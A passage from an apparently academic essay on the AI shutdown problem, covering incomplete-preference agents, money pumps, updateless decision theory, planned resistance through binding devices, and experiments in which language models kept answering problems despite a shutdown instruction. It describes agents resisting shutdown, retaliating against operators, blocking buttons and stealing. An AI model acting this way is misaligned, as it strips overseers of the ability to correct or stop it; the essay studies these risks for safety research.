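Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both rows, so it does not resist. It may know that resisting would change the odds of each shutdown time, but it won't give up paperclips to change them. Similarly, someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't bribe the owner to tilt the wheel.

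This way of reasoning would be a mistake for a driver deciding whether to pay $10 to stop someone smashing his windscreen. He is $10 better off not paying whether or not the windscreen survives, but he should still pay, because he prefers an intact windscreen and paying makes one more likely. The paperclip agent, by contrast, does not prefer a late shutdown to an early one.

To train agents of this kind, Thornley and his co-authors lower an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so that choosing at random gets the most reward. Thornley reports that this worked in simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to language models.

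### Never taking less than it turned down

The standard objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can trade its way to something worse than it started with. Suppose the paperclip agent faces three options:

- A: 5 paperclips and an early shutdown
- A minus: 4 paperclips and an early shutdown
- B: 5 paperclips and a late shutdown

An agent prefers A to A minus but has no preference between B and either of the others. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, then B for A minus. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer, it has a one in four chance of accepting both and ending up with A minus, when it could have kept A.

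John Wentworth once thought that agents with incomplete preferences were safe from losses like this because they could refuse to trade in either direction. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract that view and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. The worry for shutdown is that a capable agent would notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. If it came to prefer late shutdowns, the original problem would return.

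Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, it refuses to swap B for A minus, which is worse than A. It can still accept or refuse the first swap at random, so its preferences stay incomplete.

The policy is a form of plan-keeping because it makes the agent's choice depend on its history. An agent that has swapped A for B can't then swap B for A minus, but an agent that started with B and never held A can. An agent that satisfied separability would treat the two cases alike. The agent could also apply the policy by choosing a whole plan at the outset. It could plan to keep A or to swap once and stop, but not to swap twice, because it would then end up with A minus when it could have kept A.

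But the policy demands much less than McClennen's resolve. The agent does not prefer the A minus it refuses to B, whereas the dean in Gustafsson's example asked a resolute candidate to turn down a contract he preferred to his own.

Gustafsson replies, as he does to resolute choice in general, that options the agent can no longer have should not affect what it chooses now. Thornley grants that this may show the policy to be irrational, but says that hardly matters. An engineer only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can. Thornley's earlier essay, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), separates two conclusions that people draw from money pumps. Philosophers usually conclude that rational agents must have complete preferences, while AI safety writers conclude that advanced agents will have them. Gustafsson's reply supports the first conclusion,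 but supporting the second would require showing that training or self-modification tends to remove the policy.

An agent can follow the policy, but a trained agent may not. Thornley's training method rewards an agent for choosing randomly between lengths and does not teach it to remember the options it has refused.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice point, the agent rules out any plan still open to it that it likes less than another open plan. It then rules out any that were worse than a plan it could have followed earlier, and may pick any of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

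Petersen's rule works even for an agent that makes a new plan at every point, as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent would do after it. If the agent uses backward induction instead, the result holds without that restriction. A fully resolute agent gets the same protection automatically, because it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start. But the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, so the agent does not need to be fully resolute.

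A further worry, called trammelling, is that each refusal limits the agent's later choices. After giving up A for B, the agent always keeps B when offered A minus, just as it would if it preferred B. After enough trades, it might behave as if it had a complete ranking.

Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent chooses with what it was free to choose. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where the mule will go, but it was free to go to the water instead. Similarly, if the paperclip agent knew about both swaps in advance, keeping B was part of one acceptable plan, and keeping A was part of another.

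The argument does not work if the second offer comes as a surprise, because the agent gave up A without knowing that this would later commit it to refusing A minus. Petersen shows that such surprises can remove only some of the agent's freedom. In decision trees without chance events, and with some assumptions about how the options compare, at least one option stays open for each group of options that the agent can rank against each other. For Thornley's agent, all lives of the same length form one group. If shutdown could come at any of ten times, the agent would always have at least ten options left to choose between arbitrarily.

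In the comments on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that what an agent was free to choose is irrelevant to safety. An agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences might pick a plan that keeps operators away from the button. Petersen answers that his rule is only one part of the design, and that other conditions have to stop the agent from manipulating the button. Still, the objection shows that the rule cannot make an agent safe by itself, since it protects whichever acceptable plan the agent picks.

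Thornley's 2025 paper makes trammelling seem less important. A competent agent in the real world never gives any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero, so it never chooses between a certain early shutdown and a certain late one, only between gambles over the same possible times. Thornley shows that, with a few more conditions, his agent has complete preferences over these gambles. It compares them by adding up how well each does at each shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. The agent therefore needs incomplete preferences mainly during training, and what matters afterwards is whether its complete preferences still ignore the odds of shutdown.

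### Committing before any evidence

Petersen notes that AI safety writers often discuss resolute choice informally as "updatelessness". Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it had any evidence. The policy specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe, so the agent still responds to what it learns. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, the agent need not have actually adopted the policy earlier.

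In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, but the updateless agent still pays.

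Critics object that this moves the difficulty to when the agent commits and what it believes at that point. If its designer switches it on after the toss and includes the result in its starting beliefs, it should refuse to pay under the same theory. The starting odds also matter. Of two agents that have seen the same coin land heads, one that began with even odds would pay, while one that began by giving tails less than a 1 in 101 chance would refuse. An agent that commits earlier can gain from more situations of this kind, but its beliefs at that point are likely to be worse.

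The theory suggests that an updateless agent could be harder to correct, though no one has observed this. Suppose the agent's starting beliefs imply that people will rarely try to shut it down if it has a policy of retaliating. If someone tries anyway, an agent that chose afresh might give in to avoid a pointless fight, but an updateless agent would carry out the threat. Gauthier's test would forbid this, as it does most threats.

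### Planning to resist

If a planner keeps its plans and its overseers can read them, the overseers don't have to work out what it will prefer at each later step. Such a planner also has less reason to bind itself than a sophisticated agent, which foresees its own changes of mind and may look for a way to prevent them. A device that stops an agent from changing course could also stop its operators from redirecting it. These advantages follow from the definitions of the two kinds of agent, but experiments have not yet shown how large they are.

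The same ability can also make an agent harder to stop. Thornley describes an agent that earns $1 in each of its first two steps and receives news during the first. Half the time the news is bad, and the agent will earn nothing in its third step and then shut down. Otherwise the news is good, and the agent could earn $3 in its third step, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down before then. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown for it if the news is good, which cuts the chance of early shutdown to 20%.

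If building the robot takes no resources, Thornley's agent builds it. Resisting after good news makes more of the well-paid lives end late, which raises the average earnings of the lives that end late. Thornley calls this managing the news. He thinks it will rarely cause trouble, because an agent has to bind itself in advance to do it. Without the robot, the agent would have to resist once the good news arrived, and by then it would no longer be willing to give up what resisting requires. In practice, building a robot also takes resources, and the method that takes the fewest will probably be easy for people to notice.

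A fully resolute agent would not need the robot. Suppose resisting costs 50 cents, which the agent pays only if it gets good news. The table gives the agent's average total earnings for each shutdown time.

| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Resist after good news | $1.50 | $3.11 | $4.61 |

Thornley's agent ranks plans by the sum, so at the start it prefers the plan to resist. Once the good news arrives, it would earn 50 cents more by allowing shutdown, whether shutdown came early or late. An agent that chose afresh would therefore allow shutdown, but a resolute agent would keep to its plan and resist, and overseers would have no robot to notice. The agent would no longer prefer the plan to resist if resisting cost more than about 58 cents. Thornley does not make this argument, but it follows from his example if the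 agent can bind itself just by planning.

An agent that only refuses options worse than those it has turned down would not resist here, because it departs from a plan whenever it prefers to. This weaker kind of plan-keeping still protects the agent's incomplete preferences. But Thornley acknowledges that his agents violate the independence axiom, which exposes them to different money pumps. Full resolve would block these, but it would also allow planned resistance. An agent without full resolve might rewrite its own preferences to avoid the losses. Thornley expects this to be difficult, to use up resources, and usually to be visible to people.

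### When the instructions change

A planner can also resist correction just by carrying on with its task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

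| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained that the models could shut down by asking for the next problem. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems. Thorstad points out that the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. They may therefore have resisted in order to finish the task rather than to keep running. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which could help researchers check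 whether agents stop when they are partway through a plan.

### A stop condition inside the plan

These results suggest an obvious remedy, which is to make stopping part of the plan. The agent carries out its steps in order unless an operator tells it to stop, so a resolute agent that stops when told is still keeping its plan. Under open-minded commitment, an agent drops an intention when its own goals change, but here the operator's order ends the plan whatever the agent wants.

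The stop condition removes the conflict once the order has arrived, but it gives the agent no reason to let the order arrive. An ordinary paperclip maximiser with this condition in its plan would still give up a paperclip to make the order less likely. A stop condition alone also doesn't secure what Nate Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015 in addition to obedience. They wanted agents that do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, that repair broken safety measures, and that preserve people's ability to correct them as the agents change.

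Thornley's approach would help with the interference, since his agent won't give anything up to change the odds of shutdown. But an agent that ignores those odds can be reckless. In one of his examples, an agent earns $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing, and another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so the user would get $100 on average from working and $3 from stealing. The agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is still running at the next step. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which they could not do with an agent that resisted. Thorstad thinks solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice a lot of performance, and that people need better evidence of the danger before deciding whether to accept the loss.

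*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an order to stop as one of the ways a person tells a machine their preferences, which the machine tries to satisfy. The machine would stop because the person wanted it to, even if its plan contained no rule about stopping. However, it would have to interpret the person's wishes correctly, whereas a machine with a fixed stop condition would only have to recognise a signal.

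Either design can run into cases that nobody foresaw. Thornley imagines an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The agent does not intend to resist shutdown, and a rule about obeying the button would not have changed where it built. He recommends several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so it is unlikely to block them all by chance. If the agent hands work to other agents, they also need to stop. Thornley expects exact copies to share its attitude to shutdown, but a different program might not.

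Sometimes the operator wants the agent to change its plan rather than stop. Halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, an agent might learn that the company has changed suppliers. If its plan provides only for stopping, it can either abandon the move, leaving the records split between two systems, or carry on with the wrong supplier. The designer could add a rule to finish the current batch, return to a safe state and ask for instructions. A broader rule, to revise the plan whenever an operator asks, would cover more unexpected changes. But overseers could then no longer predict the agent's actions from the plan alone, because those actions would also depend on what people asked and how the agent understood them.
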